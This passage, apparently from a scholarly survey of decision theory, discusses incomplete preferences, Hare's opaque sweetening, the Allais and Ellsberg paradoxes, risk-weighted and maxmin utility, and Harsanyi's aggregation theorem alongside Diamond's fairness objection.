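Every utility function in your set gives the right-hand box a higher expected utility than the left-hand box. The right-hand box has an expected utility of ½u(A⁺) + ½u(B⁺), the left-hand box has ½u(A) + ½u(B), and every function gives each prize a higher utility with the dollar than without it. Suppose one function gives A a utility of 10 and B a utility of 4, another gives A 4 and B 10, and the dollar adds 1 to the utility of either prize on both functions. The right-hand box then has an expected utility of 8 on both functions, and the left-hand box has 7.

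In one column of the table, A is on the left, and you have no preference between A and B⁺. In the other, B is on the left, and you have no preference between B and A⁺. So you know in advance that you won't prefer what is in the right-hand box to what is in the left. The first function gives the left-hand box 10 and the right-hand box 5 in one column, and 4 and 11 in the other. The second function gives the same values with the columns swapped. The extra dollar determines which box has the higher value only when we add up the columns.

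### Is the dollar optional?

One argument that you may take either box is that you would be free to do so if you could look inside, and it seems strange that you should lose this freedom because you can't. Bales and colleagues defend a principle they call Competitiveness, which says that an action is permissible if, however the world turns out to be, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. They see this as a natural extension of dominance reasoning to people with incomplete rankings. Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2014 that a theory that obliges you to take the dollar imposes "requirements that transcend what we actually care about", because you can be certain that obeying it won't get you anything better.

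Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that we can't always adopt the attitudes of our better-informed selves. For example, one gamble on a coin might pay A⁺ on heads and A on tails, and another might pay A on heads and A⁺ on tails. You know that you would prefer one of them if you knew how the coin had landed, but you should still be indifferent now. So deference needs some restriction, and it is hard to find one that lets you adopt your informed self's lack of a preference but not attitudes that you clearly shouldn't have yet.

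They also argue that the thought behind Schoenfield's objection leads to a circle. If states in which neither outcome is preferred count for nothing, then a gamble that is never worse than another and sometimes better should be preferred to it. Take three equally likely states and three gambles:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A⁺ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A⁺ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A⁺ |

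G₁ is better than G₂ in state 1 and unranked against it in the other two, so you should prefer G₁ to G₂. For the same reason, you should prefer G₂ to G₃, and G₃ to G₁. Competitiveness alone doesn't produce this cycle, because it only permits choices. But Bales and colleagues also find a stronger principle plausible, on which you must choose a competitive action whenever one is available. If you are offered these gambles two at a time, this principle requires you to choose G₁ over G₂, G₂ over G₃ and G₃ over G₁.

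### Arguments for taking the dollar

Hare's simplest argument is that the dollar gives you a reason to take the right-hand box, and you have no reason to take the left. Bales and colleagues answer with a case in which a charity offers two boxes to someone who has lost all their clothes in a fire. A coin toss determines which box gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop. The right-hand box also contains a dollar. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes in the left-hand box and the charity also puts a suit in each box.

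The person would love to have both a suit and casual clothes, and the left-hand box gives an even chance of getting both, so they should take it. But each voucher is equally likely to be in either box, and so is a suit, so counting reasons item by item leaves the dollar as the only difference and gives the wrong answer. So Hare's argument isn't valid for every case. However, the counterexample works because a suit is worth much more to someone who also gets casual clothes, whereas in Hare's case the dollar is a small improvement to either prize.

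Hare's other argument compares the two-box case with a case that has only one box. A coin toss has put either A or B in the box, and you can take the box with or without an extra dollar. Obviously you should take the dollar. Taking it gives you an even chance of A⁺ or B⁺, and leaving it gives you an even chance of A or B, exactly as in the two-box case. If only the chances of the prizes matter, you should take the dollar in both cases.

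Bales and colleagues deny that only the chances matter. With a single box, you prefer the result of taking the dollar in every state, but with two boxes there is no state in which you prefer it. They add that taking the dollar is obviously right in the single-box case whatever the odds, so you should still take it if the box has a one-in-six chance of containing A. But if there is a one-in-six chance that A is in the right-hand box of two, even prospectism, Hare's preferred theory, permits taking the left. Prospectism permits an action if it has the highest expected utility on some way of filling in your preferences, which makes it very close to Levi's rule. A defender of prospectism can accept this difference between the single-box and two-box cases. The left-hand box has a five-in-six chance of containing A at those odds, and anyone who leans towards A can weigh that advantage, which is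 absent at even odds, against the dollar.

The general principle behind the comparison is stochastic dominance. It requires you to prefer one gamble to another if, for every prize, the first gives at least as high a chance of something you like at least as much as that prize, and a higher chance for at least one prize. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), by Ralf Bader, argues that this principle applies even when some of the prizes are unranked. The principle implies that you should take the dollar, and applying it doesn't require sets of utility functions.

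Francis and Gustafsson try to derive the same answer from premises that someone with gaps might already accept. The crucial step is to show that you should not care which side of the coin goes with A and which with B. Let C be something much worse than either, such as eating poison. Nobody doubts that you should be indifferent between "A on heads, C on tails" and "C on heads, A on tails", since A and C are clearly ranked, and the same goes for B and C. Now compare four gambles over three equally likely states:

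| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | A | B | C |
| H₂ | C | B | A |
| H₃ | B | C | A |
| H₄ | B | A | C |

Each row differs from the one above only by swapping C with A or with B. By the sure-thing principle, you can ignore the state in which two adjacent rows give the same prize, so you should be indifferent between each row and the next. By transitivity, you should be indifferent between H₁ and H₄. H₄ is H₁ with A and B swapped, so you should be indifferent to that swap too. In Hare's case, before the dollar is added, you should therefore be indifferent to swapping the prizes between the boxes. After the swap, the right-hand box has the better prize in each state.

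This seems to me the best argument for taking the dollar, because the only swaps it assumes to be harmless involve prizes that are clearly ranked. But it relies on the sure-thing principle, so it has less force against someone who already doubts independence.

### Negative Dominance against independence

Lederman accepts that you should take Hare's dollar, but raises a different problem that remains even if you do. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. She always wants more of each, and she is neither risk-averse nor risk-seeking. At least in small numbers, she values each extra marble as much as the last, and likewise for matchsticks. But she has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or between keeping what she has and trading two matchsticks for four marbles.

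In what Lederman calls the Hard Game, a coin toss decides which of these two trades Mira gets. On average she gains one marble and one matchstick, so every utility function that values both in fixed proportions favours playing. On the multi-utility theory, Mira must prefer playing to keeping what she has, even though she doesn't prefer either trade to keeping what she has.

That preference violates a principle Lederman calls Negative Dominance, on which someone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some prize of the first to some prize of the second. The principle is hardly controversial for someone with complete preferences. If they prefer no prize of the first lottery to any prize of the second, then they like every prize of the second at least as much as every prize of the first, and no sensible theory would recommend the first lottery.

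Mira could try to escape by denying that a game is worth its average yield when its prizes differ in both marbles and matchsticks. But Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, shows that independence leads to the same preference even if we use averages only for games in which a single kind of item varies. The argument goes like this:

1. Mira is indifferent between what she has and an even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks. The same is true for marbles.
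2. By independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a fair four-sided die that wins four matchsticks, loses four matchsticks, wins four marbles or loses four marbles.
3. Improve the die by adding four marbles to the result that loses matchsticks, and four matchsticks to the result that loses marbles. Mira prefers the improved die to what she has.
4. Two results of the improved die now bring four marbles, one at a cost of four matchsticks and the other at no cost. An even chance of these is worth four marbles for two matchsticks. The other two results bring four matchsticks, and an even chance of them is worth four matchsticks for two marbles.
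5. By independence, the improved die is exactly as good for Mira as the Hard Game, so she prefers the Hard Game to what she has.

The result also holds if Mira's tastes are less simple. Lederman proves versions in which she cares less about each additional marble or dislikes risk, and in which she accepts trades at generous enough rates. Her ranking must still have gaps in both directions, for some trades that gain her marbles and lose her matchsticks and for some that do the reverse.

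Hare's case doesn't settle this. Negative Dominance allows you to prefer the right-hand box, because it might contain A⁺, the left-hand box might contain A, and you prefer A⁺ to A. It doesn't matter that A⁺ and A turn up in different states. In the Hard Game, no rearrangement of the prizes gives Mira anything she prefers to what she has. Competitiveness permits Mira to refuse the Hard Game, and its supporters have to give up independence anyway.

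They may have to give up more than that. Compare two bets on the same coin toss. The first loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails, and the second loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails. Mira values the first bet at nothing and the second at one free marble. But in each state the difference between the prizes is a trade she can't rank, so Competitiveness permits her to choose the matchstick bet. Hare himself developed and then rejected deferentialism, a theory on which his dollar is optional. It allows a different utility function for each state, and Lederman shows that it even permits Mira to turn down a coin toss that wins a hundred matchsticks or loses one.

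The best argument for Negative Dominance is that Mira's choices look strange without it. If she can make either of the two trades or keep what she has, she may pick any of the three. But if she must choose between keeping what she has and tossing a coin to decide which trade to make, she has to toss the coin, although she doesn't care about coin tosses as such. Levi's rule removes this particular oddity, because it already forbids her to keep what she has when both trades are on offer. In that three-way choice, her current collection is in the same position as the suburban house.

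Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance. In their example, someone chooses between a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday and a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the fixed package beats its average on both counts. Someone who values money and holidays in proportion to their amount would presumably prefer the fixed package, even if they couldn't rank it against either of the gamble's possible outcomes. Many readers will share this intuition, but Lederman would say that averages leave out something important. A coin toss that wins four of both items or loses two of both has the same average as the Hard Game, and Mira could sensibly want to play only one of them.

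Someone who thinks hard cases are vague, as Broome does, can more easily accept the Hard Game. The two trades together would give Mira two more marbles and two more matchsticks. So on every utility function that values both in fixed proportions, at least one of the trades is an improvement, though not always the same one. The game can then be definitely better for her even though neither trade is definitely better. Lederman finds this explanation fairly attractive, but it isn't available to Raz or anyone else who thinks the options themselves are incomparable.

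Lederman also develops a theory for people who would rather keep Negative Dominance. It retains stochastic dominance, but a game is worth its average yield only if all its prizes are ranked against one another. Under this theory, Mira should take Hare's dollar and play the game that wins four of both or loses two of both, but she may refuse the Hard Game. Lederman proves that these principles are consistent, but he isn't sure that the theory is right, and he takes seriously the possibility that rational preferences have to be complete. The theory also gives up independence, even though Mira is neutral about risk. Most people who reject the axiom do so because they are not risk-neutral.

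## Attitudes to risk and ambiguity that violate independence

Someone can be cautious about money and still satisfy independence. The French economist Maurice Allais thought that a sensible person may also be cautious in another way, by caring about how a lottery's outcomes are spread as well as about the outcomes themselves. In 1952 he devised two choices in which this attitude conflicts with every utility function.

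### The Allais choices

The Allais paradox involves four lotteries whose prizes depend on which of 100 numbered tickets is drawn at random.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L₂ | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L₃ | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L₄ | $0 | $5M | $0 |

You choose between L₁ and L₂, and then, separately, between L₃ and L₄. Many people take the sure million in one choice and the shot at $5 million in the other, so they prefer L₁ to L₂ and L₄ to L₃. No utility function allows this:

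- L₁ ≻ L₂ requires u($1M) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.89u($1M) + 0.01u($0). Subtracting 0.89u($1M) from both sides leaves 0.11u($1M) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0).
- L₄ ≻ L₃ requires 0.10u($5M) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1M) + 0.89u($0). Subtracting 0.89u($0) from both sides leaves 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1M).

The two results contradict each other whatever numbers we put in.

*The Allais paradox* (Mongin 2019) traces the conflict to independence by introducing another lottery, K, which pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. L₁ combines an 11 per cent chance of $1 million with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, and L₂ replaces the 11 per cent chance of $1 million with an 11 per cent chance of K. L₃ and L₄ are the same two mixtures with an 89 per cent chance of $0 instead of $1 million. Independence therefore requires the same preference in both choices.

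This argument assumes that people treat a lottery over lotteries as the simple lottery with the same final odds. A few theorists give up that assumption and keep independence. Mongin suspects that most others blame independence largely because rival theories are easier to develop if they keep the assumption.

### What Allais thought the choices showed

According to Mongin, Allais wanted to know whether a *rational* person has to follow expected utility theory. He asked only that such a person have a complete and transitive ranking, use objective probabilities where they exist, and respect stochastic dominance, and these conditions don't imply the theory. Textbooks usually present the Allais choices as evidence about how people behave. But among the theory's defenders at the 1952 Paris conference where Allais clashed with Savage and Paul Samuelson, only Milton Friedman was prepared to argue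 that it describes real people.

Allais defended the choices by arguing that a very prudent person may put special value on certainty, which only L₁ offers. He also argued that the chances in a lottery can complement each other, so an 11% chance of winning $1 million can have a different value in L₁, where the other 89% brings the same prize, than in L₃, where it brings nothing.

The idea that chances complement each other is more general, because it also covers cases without a sure prize. Allais's colleague Morlat described a grim one at the conference, with prizes in francs:

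| | Guillotine | 1,000 F | 2,000 F | 1,000,000 F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 1% | 49% | 50% | – |
| M₂ | 2% | 48% | – | 50% |
| M₃ | 49% | 1% | 50% | – |
| M₄ | 50% | – | – | 50% |

Morlat reported that many reasonable people preferred M₁ to M₂ but M₄ to M₃. An extra one per cent risk of death looks much more serious when you are almost safe than when your chance of dying is already about a half. Independence rules out this combination of preferences too, since moving from M₁ to M₂ changes the probabilities in the same way as moving from M₃ to M₄.

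Mongin compares Allais's reasons to features of someone's taste for money, such as how quickly extra money loses its value for them. Consistency neither requires nor forbids these features. On this reading, Allais's reasons support the claim that a rational person *may* depart from expected utility theory. They don't by themselves establish the stronger claim, which tempted Allais, that a very prudent person would sometimes be irrational to follow the theory.

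### Savage's tickets

Savage admitted that he had first chosen L₁ and L₄. He then laid the prizes out on tickets, as in the first table, and noticed that the two lotteries in each pair pay the same on tickets 12–100. Once he ignored those tickets, the two choices were identical. He preferred the sure million in both, and decided that his initial preference for L₄ had been a mistake.

In 1972 the economist Ole Hagen pointed out that Savage's argument depends on a convenient assignment of prizes to tickets. If L₄ pays its $5 million on tickets 91–100, the odds are the same, but crossing out the shared columns no longer makes the two choices identical. Mongin regards the argument as specious for this reason. However, someone who cares only about prizes and odds can't object to Savage's arrangement, since they should rank the lotteries the same way however the prizes are assigned. They have to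 argue instead that shared columns can matter even in his arrangement.

Savage claimed that hardly any other principle of decision "finds such ready acceptance" as the sure-thing principle. He illustrated it with a businessman who decides to buy a property because he would buy it whether the Republican or the Democrat won the election. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, observe that this example illustrates dominance instead. It compares only two acts, whereas the sure-thing principle involves four. This weakens Savage's appeal to the example, because the main theories that permit the Allais choices also recommend buying if buying leads to a better outcome whoever wins.

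### Rank-dependent and risk-weighted utility

The economist John Quiggin published one such theory, now called rank-dependent utility, in 1982. The philosopher Lara Buchak defended a version of it, which she calls risk-weighted expected utility, as a standard of rationality in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. She applies it to a person's own degrees of belief as well as to given probabilities.

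To calculate the value of a lottery, list its outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The value is

V = u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The calculation starts from the worst outcome, because the person is sure to do at least that well. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much. The risk function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) is lower than p for probabilities between 0 and 1, the person gives less weight to improvements they might not get, so the worst outcomes count for more.

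Take u($0) = 0, u($1M) = 1, u($5M) = 2 and r(p) = p²:

| | Calculation | Risk-weighted value | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L₂ | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| L₃ | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| L₄ | 0.10² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The risk-weighted values match the common choices. Choosing L₁ over L₂ raises the chance of getting at least $1 million from 99 to 100 per cent, which is worth 0.0199. Choosing L₃ over L₄ raises it from 10 to 11 per cent, which is worth 0.0021. Both choices give up a 10 per cent chance of getting $5 million instead of $1 million, which is worth 0.01.

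The same risk function can also produce Morlat's choices. If the guillotine and the three prizes have utilities of 0, 100, 101 and 107, M₁ scores 98.26 against 97.79 for M₂, and M₄ scores 26.75 against 26.26 for M₃.

Squaring the probabilities doesn't explain every violation of independence, though. In another well-known case, people prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. With r(p) = p², the weight on the $4,000 prize is 0.64 times the weight on the $3,000 prize in both choices, so anyone who prefers the $3,000 option in the first choice must also prefer it in the second. The function r(p) = (p + p²)/2 allows both of the observed preferences, even if utility is proportional to money. It also allows the Allais choices if u($5M) is 1.2 instead of 2.

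Rank-dependent utility keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity, and it satisfies stochastic dominance. It also satisfies the sure-thing principle among gambles for which the ranking of tickets by payoff is the same. The ranking is not the same across the Allais lotteries, because ticket 1 is the worst one to draw under L₂ and among the best under L₃.

### Fanning out

The other main family of theories comes from Mark Machina, who also published his version in 1982. We can picture it by plotting each lottery on a graph, with the chance of $0 on the horizontal axis and the chance of $5 million on the vertical axis. Any remaining probability goes to $1 million. Moving from L₁ to L₂ takes us one percentage point right and ten up, and so does moving from L₃ to L₄.

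An indifference curve joins lotteries that a person finds equally good. Under expected utility theory, these curves are parallel straight lines, so a person who welcomes the move from one starting point also welcomes it from the other. Machina proposed that the curves instead fan out, becoming steeper among better lotteries. To accept one extra percentage point of risk of getting nothing, the person then needs more than ten extra points of chance at $5 million around L₁, but fewer than ten around L₃.

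Machina assumed only that preferences respond smoothly to changes in probability. For small changes, a person then behaves almost like someone who maximises expected utility, but their utility function can vary with the lottery they start from. Fanning out is the additional hypothesis that people become more averse to risk as their prospects improve.

### Ellsberg's urn

All these theories can take the probabilities as given. In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg published a case in which people don't know them. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, in a proportion you don't know. You will draw one ball at random.

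| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. A sensible reason for this is that the bets they choose have known chances of winning, 1/3 and 2/3, whereas a bet on black could have any chance from 0 to 2/3, and a bet on red or yellow any chance from 1/3 to 1. Economists call this lack of known chances ambiguity.

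But no assignment of probabilities fits the choices. If the person prefers the bet with the better chance of winning, preferring red to black implies that red is more probable than black. The other preference implies that black or yellow is more probable than red or yellow, so black is more probable than red. Changing the utility of $100 doesn't remove the contradiction, and neither does Buchak's risk function, because with a single set of probabilities her formula also ranks the more probable win higher.

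The yellow column is the same within each pair, so the choices violate the sure-thing principle. Pawitan and Lee find the principle reasonable for a race between three horses with the payoffs in this table. But in Ellsberg's urn, adding yellow to a bet on black turns an unknown chance into a known one, and adding yellow to a bet on red does the reverse. The chances therefore complement each other in the way Allais described.

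### Judging a bet by its worst case

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that accounts for Ellsberg's choices, called maxmin expected utility. The person has a set C of probability distributions that they take seriously, and values an act f at

V(f) = the lowest value of EU(f, P) for any P in C,

where EU(f, P) is the expected utility of f under the distribution P. They then choose the act with the highest value.

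Suppose C includes every possible mix of black and yellow balls, u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1. The bet on red is worth 1/3 and the bet on black is worth 0, because there might be no black balls. The bet on black or yellow is worth 2/3, but the bet on red or yellow is worth only 1/3, because there might be no yellow balls. These values match the common choices of red over black, and of black or yellow over red or yellow.

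This rule uses the same kind of set as Bewley's theory. On Bewley's theory, someone with this set would leave the bets on red and black unranked. The maxmin rule gives each act a single number, so it satisfies completeness, but it violates independence. The two rules can also lead to different actions. Someone who already holds the $10 bet on rain from the previous section keeps it under Bewley's inertia rule, but gives it up under the maxmin rule because its worst expected value is negative.

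Under the maxmin rule, hedging between two bets can also be better than taking either one. In the urn case, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0. If the person tosses a fair coin to decide which of the two to take, their chance of winning is 1/3 whatever is in the urn, so the toss is worth 1/3. Under independence, a mixture of two equally good bets can't be better than both. Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with a weaker axiom, which covers only mixtures with options whose value doesn't depend on the state, and add an axiom that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either.

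The objection that the theory is too pessimistic is strongest when the set of distributions includes every possible mix of balls. A person with that set would rather have a penny than a bet that pays $1 million if the ball is black. But the set can be smaller. Someone who is confident that there are between 20 and 40 black balls values the bet on black at 2/9 and still makes both of Ellsberg's choices. It is harder to explain why the least favourable distribution in the set should decide everything when the person has no reason to think it more likely than the others.

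### Did we describe the outcomes too coarsely?

Many defenders of independence reply that the Allais choices don't violate it. If you choose L₂ and draw ticket 1, you get nothing after turning down a sure million, and you may feel terrible. If you draw it after choosing L₄, you may feel less bad, because you would probably have won nothing anyway. If getting nothing is a different outcome in each case, the two outcomes can have different utilities, and the contradiction disappears.

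With the utilities used above, L₂ has an expected utility of 1.09 if we ignore regret. To bring it below 1, "nothing, after turning down a sure million" needs a utility below −9, which makes the regret more than nine times as bad as losing a million. If u($5M) is only 1.2, a utility below −1 is enough. So regret can explain the choices of someone who cares little about the extra $4 million, but it is less convincing for someone who cares about it a lot.

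A bigger problem is that unlimited redescription can make any choices fit the axioms. If every prize counts as a different outcome depending on which other lottery was available, the two Allais choices have no outcomes in common, so independence does not constrain how they relate.

John Broome therefore proposed in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods* that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses a very similar rule, on which two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. It applies this rule to someone who can stay at home, visit Rome or go mountaineering. Staying at home may be worse when the alternative was mountaineering, because it is then cowardly. The person may care about being a coward, so the description of the outcome should include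 the cowardice, but not the mere fact that a different trip was on offer.

These limits give the axiom content again, but it is no longer purely formal, because applying it requires us to decide which differences a rational person may care about. Someone who thinks it is never irrational to care about something can't use the limits to rule anything out.

Broome thought finer distinctions between outcomes protect independence against Allais. If regret is a good reason for the common choices, it is also a good reason to distinguish the outcomes, so the choices don't violate the axiom. Otherwise, regret doesn't justify the choices. This works well for regret, which is part of what happens to the person. It works less well for someone who expects to feel no regret and just values having a guaranteed minimum. The guarantee is a feature of L₁, the option of a certain million, as a whole, and isn't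 an extra good that the person receives along with the money.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, develop the redescription strategy formally. Their outcomes record which option the person chose, what it led to, and what each alternative would have led to. They are interested partly in medicine, where a doctor may think it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to let the patient die by withholding it. They show that someone who cares about what the alternatives would have led to can satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms over these richer outcomes, even if their preferences violate independence when outcomes record only what actually happens.

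They apply this to the $3,000 and $4,000 gambles described above, using David Bell's 1982 formula for regret. The formula produces both common choices if the gambles are independent and its regret parameter is 0.003 or more. But at 0.003, getting nothing when the other gamble would have paid $3,000 feels as bad as losing about another $8,100. The parameter can be as low as about 0.0023, which reduces the equivalent loss to roughly $1,000.

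Koch and colleagues also find that these preferences reduce to ordinary expected utility theory if we add an axiom that it doesn't matter what the alternatives would have led to. So a person who makes the Allais choices out of regret can keep independence and reject this axiom. Someone who makes them only because of how a lottery's own outcomes are spread satisfies the axiom but still violates independence over the richer outcomes.

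### A reason or a mistake?

Samuelson argued at the Paris conference that caring about the spread is a mistake. Only one ticket comes up, and if it is one of tickets 12–100, it makes no difference whether you chose L₁ or L₂, so only the other tickets should matter to your choice. Denying this is awkward for the person in our worked example. They value K at 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, and so prefer it to a sure million. If they learned that the ticket was between 1 and 11, they would want L₂, and if they learned that it was any other ticket, they wouldn't mind having L₂. Yet before the draw they prefer L₁. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses similar reversals to construct money pumps against such people.

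Allais answered that Samuelson reasons as if the person already knew part of the result. Before the draw, the person is choosing a whole lottery, and they have a guarantee only while any of the 100 tickets could still be drawn. This is a fair reply to the claim that the shared tickets *can't* matter, but it doesn't explain why they should.

Buchak's proposed explanation is that a person's utilities measure how much they want each outcome and their probabilities measure how likely they think it is, but neither settles how much a possible gain should count against a worse minimum. People who agree about everything else can reasonably weigh the two differently. A common objection is that over many similar gambles, maximising the average will almost certainly leave a person better off. But nobody is offered a sure million over and over, and the average of a series they will never face seems a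 weak reason to give up a guarantee.

A harder problem for Buchak is that people also face many other risks, which can change which lottery her theory recommends. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raised a difficulty of this kind in 2017. Suppose the person in the worked example also faces an unrelated coin toss, perhaps over their health, that adds either 0 or 10 to the utility of whatever they win. The risk-weighted value of L₁ is now 3.5 and that of L₂ is about 3.54, so they should take L₂. Under expected utility theory, an independent risk that adds to utility in this way never changes which lottery is better.

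Buchak's defenders can say that this is how it should be, because someone whose future is already uncertain gets little security from a sure million. That seems reasonable when the other risk is large and the person is thinking about it. But it undermines the original argument for the theory, since people who find L₁ obviously better seldom consider what other risks they face.

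## Fairness between people as a reason to violate independence

Buchak's argument is about how one person weighs their own good and bad prospects. Someone who chooses for several people also has to decide who gets which chances. That decision is the basis of a different argument against independence, first made as an objection to a theorem about social welfare.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, studied how to rank lotteries on behalf of a whole society. We can imagine an impartial planner who does the ranking. The usual version of his theorem makes three assumptions:

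- Each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The planner's ranking satisfies them too.
- The planner respects unanimity (the Pareto principle). If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner. If someone prefers X to Y and nobody prefers Y to X, the planner prefers X.

It follows that the planner ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities,

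W = a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + aₙeₙ,

where eᵢ is person i's expected utility and every weight aᵢ is positive. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, but later writers repaired it, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives a new proof that doesn't rely on other mathematical theorems.

Suppose that Ann and Bob are the whole society. If each person's expected utility is the same in two lotteries, both people are indifferent between the lotteries, so by the Pareto principle the planner is too. The value of a lottery to the planner therefore depends only on their expected utilities, e₁ and e₂. So far the formula could be a sum, a product or something more complicated. If two lotteries are mixed in equal parts, each person's expected utility from the mixture is halfway between their expected utilities from the two lotteries. If the planner satisfies independence and the other axioms,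 the mixture's social value is also halfway between the two social values. Only a weighted sum, possibly with an added constant, has this property for every mixture.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we double all of Ann's utilities, which the theory always allows, we have to halve her weight to keep the same ranking. Amartya Sen and others have therefore disputed whether the result supports utilitarianism as a moral theory. But whatever the weights are, how expected utility is spread between people matters to the planner only if it changes the weighted sum.

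### Diamond's objection

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to the assumption that the planner satisfies independence. Suppose Ann and Bob equally need a single kidney and have equal claims to it. Let A be giving it to Ann and B be giving it to Bob.

1. The planner is indifferent between A and B.
2. By independence, the planner is also indifferent between ½A + ½A and ½B + ½A, because these mix A and B with the same third option.
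3. ½A + ½A is just A, and ½B + ½A is a fair coin toss. So the planner is indifferent between giving the kidney to Ann and tossing a coin for it.

Yet the toss seems fairer, because it gives Bob a chance.

Many people share this intuition. In 1841 a sailor called Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck. The judge at his trial said the victims should have been chosen by lot, since people with equal rights can't be put on an equal footing in any other way. He added that drawing lots guards against partiality and oppression. This second reason is compatible with independence, because a planner who wants to prevent corruption can prefer a lottery for its effects. Diamond's objection is that the toss is better even if the planner is honest.

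Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, point out that this preference conflicts with an even weaker principle, that two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good however things turn out. Whichever way the coin lands, giving the kidney to the winner is as good as giving it to Ann. The theories in the previous section therefore cannot accommodate Diamond's preference. Rank-dependent utility, for example, gives the toss the same value as A, because every possible outcome of the toss has that value.

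Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who act for society must follow "if anything, higher standards of rationality" than in their private affairs. Sen answered that he didn't believe a higher standard meant satisfying the independence axiom. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) uses Harsanyi's reply against him, because his assumption rules out society being more averse to risk than its members are. Someone might well think that a government should be more careful with people's lives than those people are.

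### A welfare function that favours the toss

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, showed that a planner can prefer the toss and still have a precise theory of social welfare. They keep expected utility theory for individuals and the Pareto principle, but replace independence at the social level. In the simplest case with two people, social welfare is

W = e₁ + e₂ + k·e₁·e₂,

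where k is a positive number that measures how much the planner cares about equal chances. If getting the kidney has a utility of 1 for each person and not getting it has a utility of 0, the options compare like this:

| | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the kidney | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lottery that favours Ann two to one | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 + 2k/9 |
| Fair toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 + k/4 |

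The fair toss is best for any positive k. If k is zero, we are back to Harsanyi's sum, and all three options have a value of 1.

Epstein and Segal derive functions of this kind from two new axioms. The first, a preference for randomisation, applies when the planner is indifferent between X and Y but at least one person prefers X and at least one prefers Y. The planner must then prefer an even chance of X or Y to either option. The second, mixture symmetry, requires a planner who is indifferent between X and Y to be indifferent between a lottery with a two-thirds chance of X and a one-third chance of Y and a lottery with those chances swapped, and likewise for any other odds. These two axioms, continuity and the Pareto principle all hold exactly when the planner's ranking can be represented by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities that increases in each of them and favours mixtures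 of equally good options.

A planner who only wants to favour the toss could use many other formulas. Adding the square roots of the expected utilities, for example, gives the toss about 1.41 and A 1. Mixture symmetry narrows the choice to quadratic functions. Epstein and Segal defend it by arguing that if the competing claims balance, favouring one side's better odds over the other's would be a bias. This is convincing for Ann and Bob, whose situations mirror each other, but less so if X gives one patient a kidney and Y gives a thousand people some small benefit. A planner might then care more about keeping the patient's chances up than about the odds of the small benefits, even if X and Y are equally good overall.

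The planner can also prefer a lottery when every prize in it is worse than the alternative. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss a case in which whoever wins a toss gets slightly less than someone who is simply given the good. Suppose that organising the toss delays the operation, and the delay reduces the winner's benefit by 10 per cent. With k = 1, the toss is worth 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.45², or about 1.10, so the planner still prefers it to giving Ann the kidney at once, and would do so for any loss up to about 17 per cent. But both possible results of the toss, a delayed operation for Ann and a delayed operation for Bob, are worse than an immediate operation for Ann.

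### Is fairness part of the outcome?

The obvious reply is that our description of the prizes leaves out whether Bob had a chance at the kidney. He had one if Ann won it in a toss, but not if the planner gave it to her outright. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that apparent violations of expected utility theory, including this kind, disappear if we distinguish outcomes finely enough.

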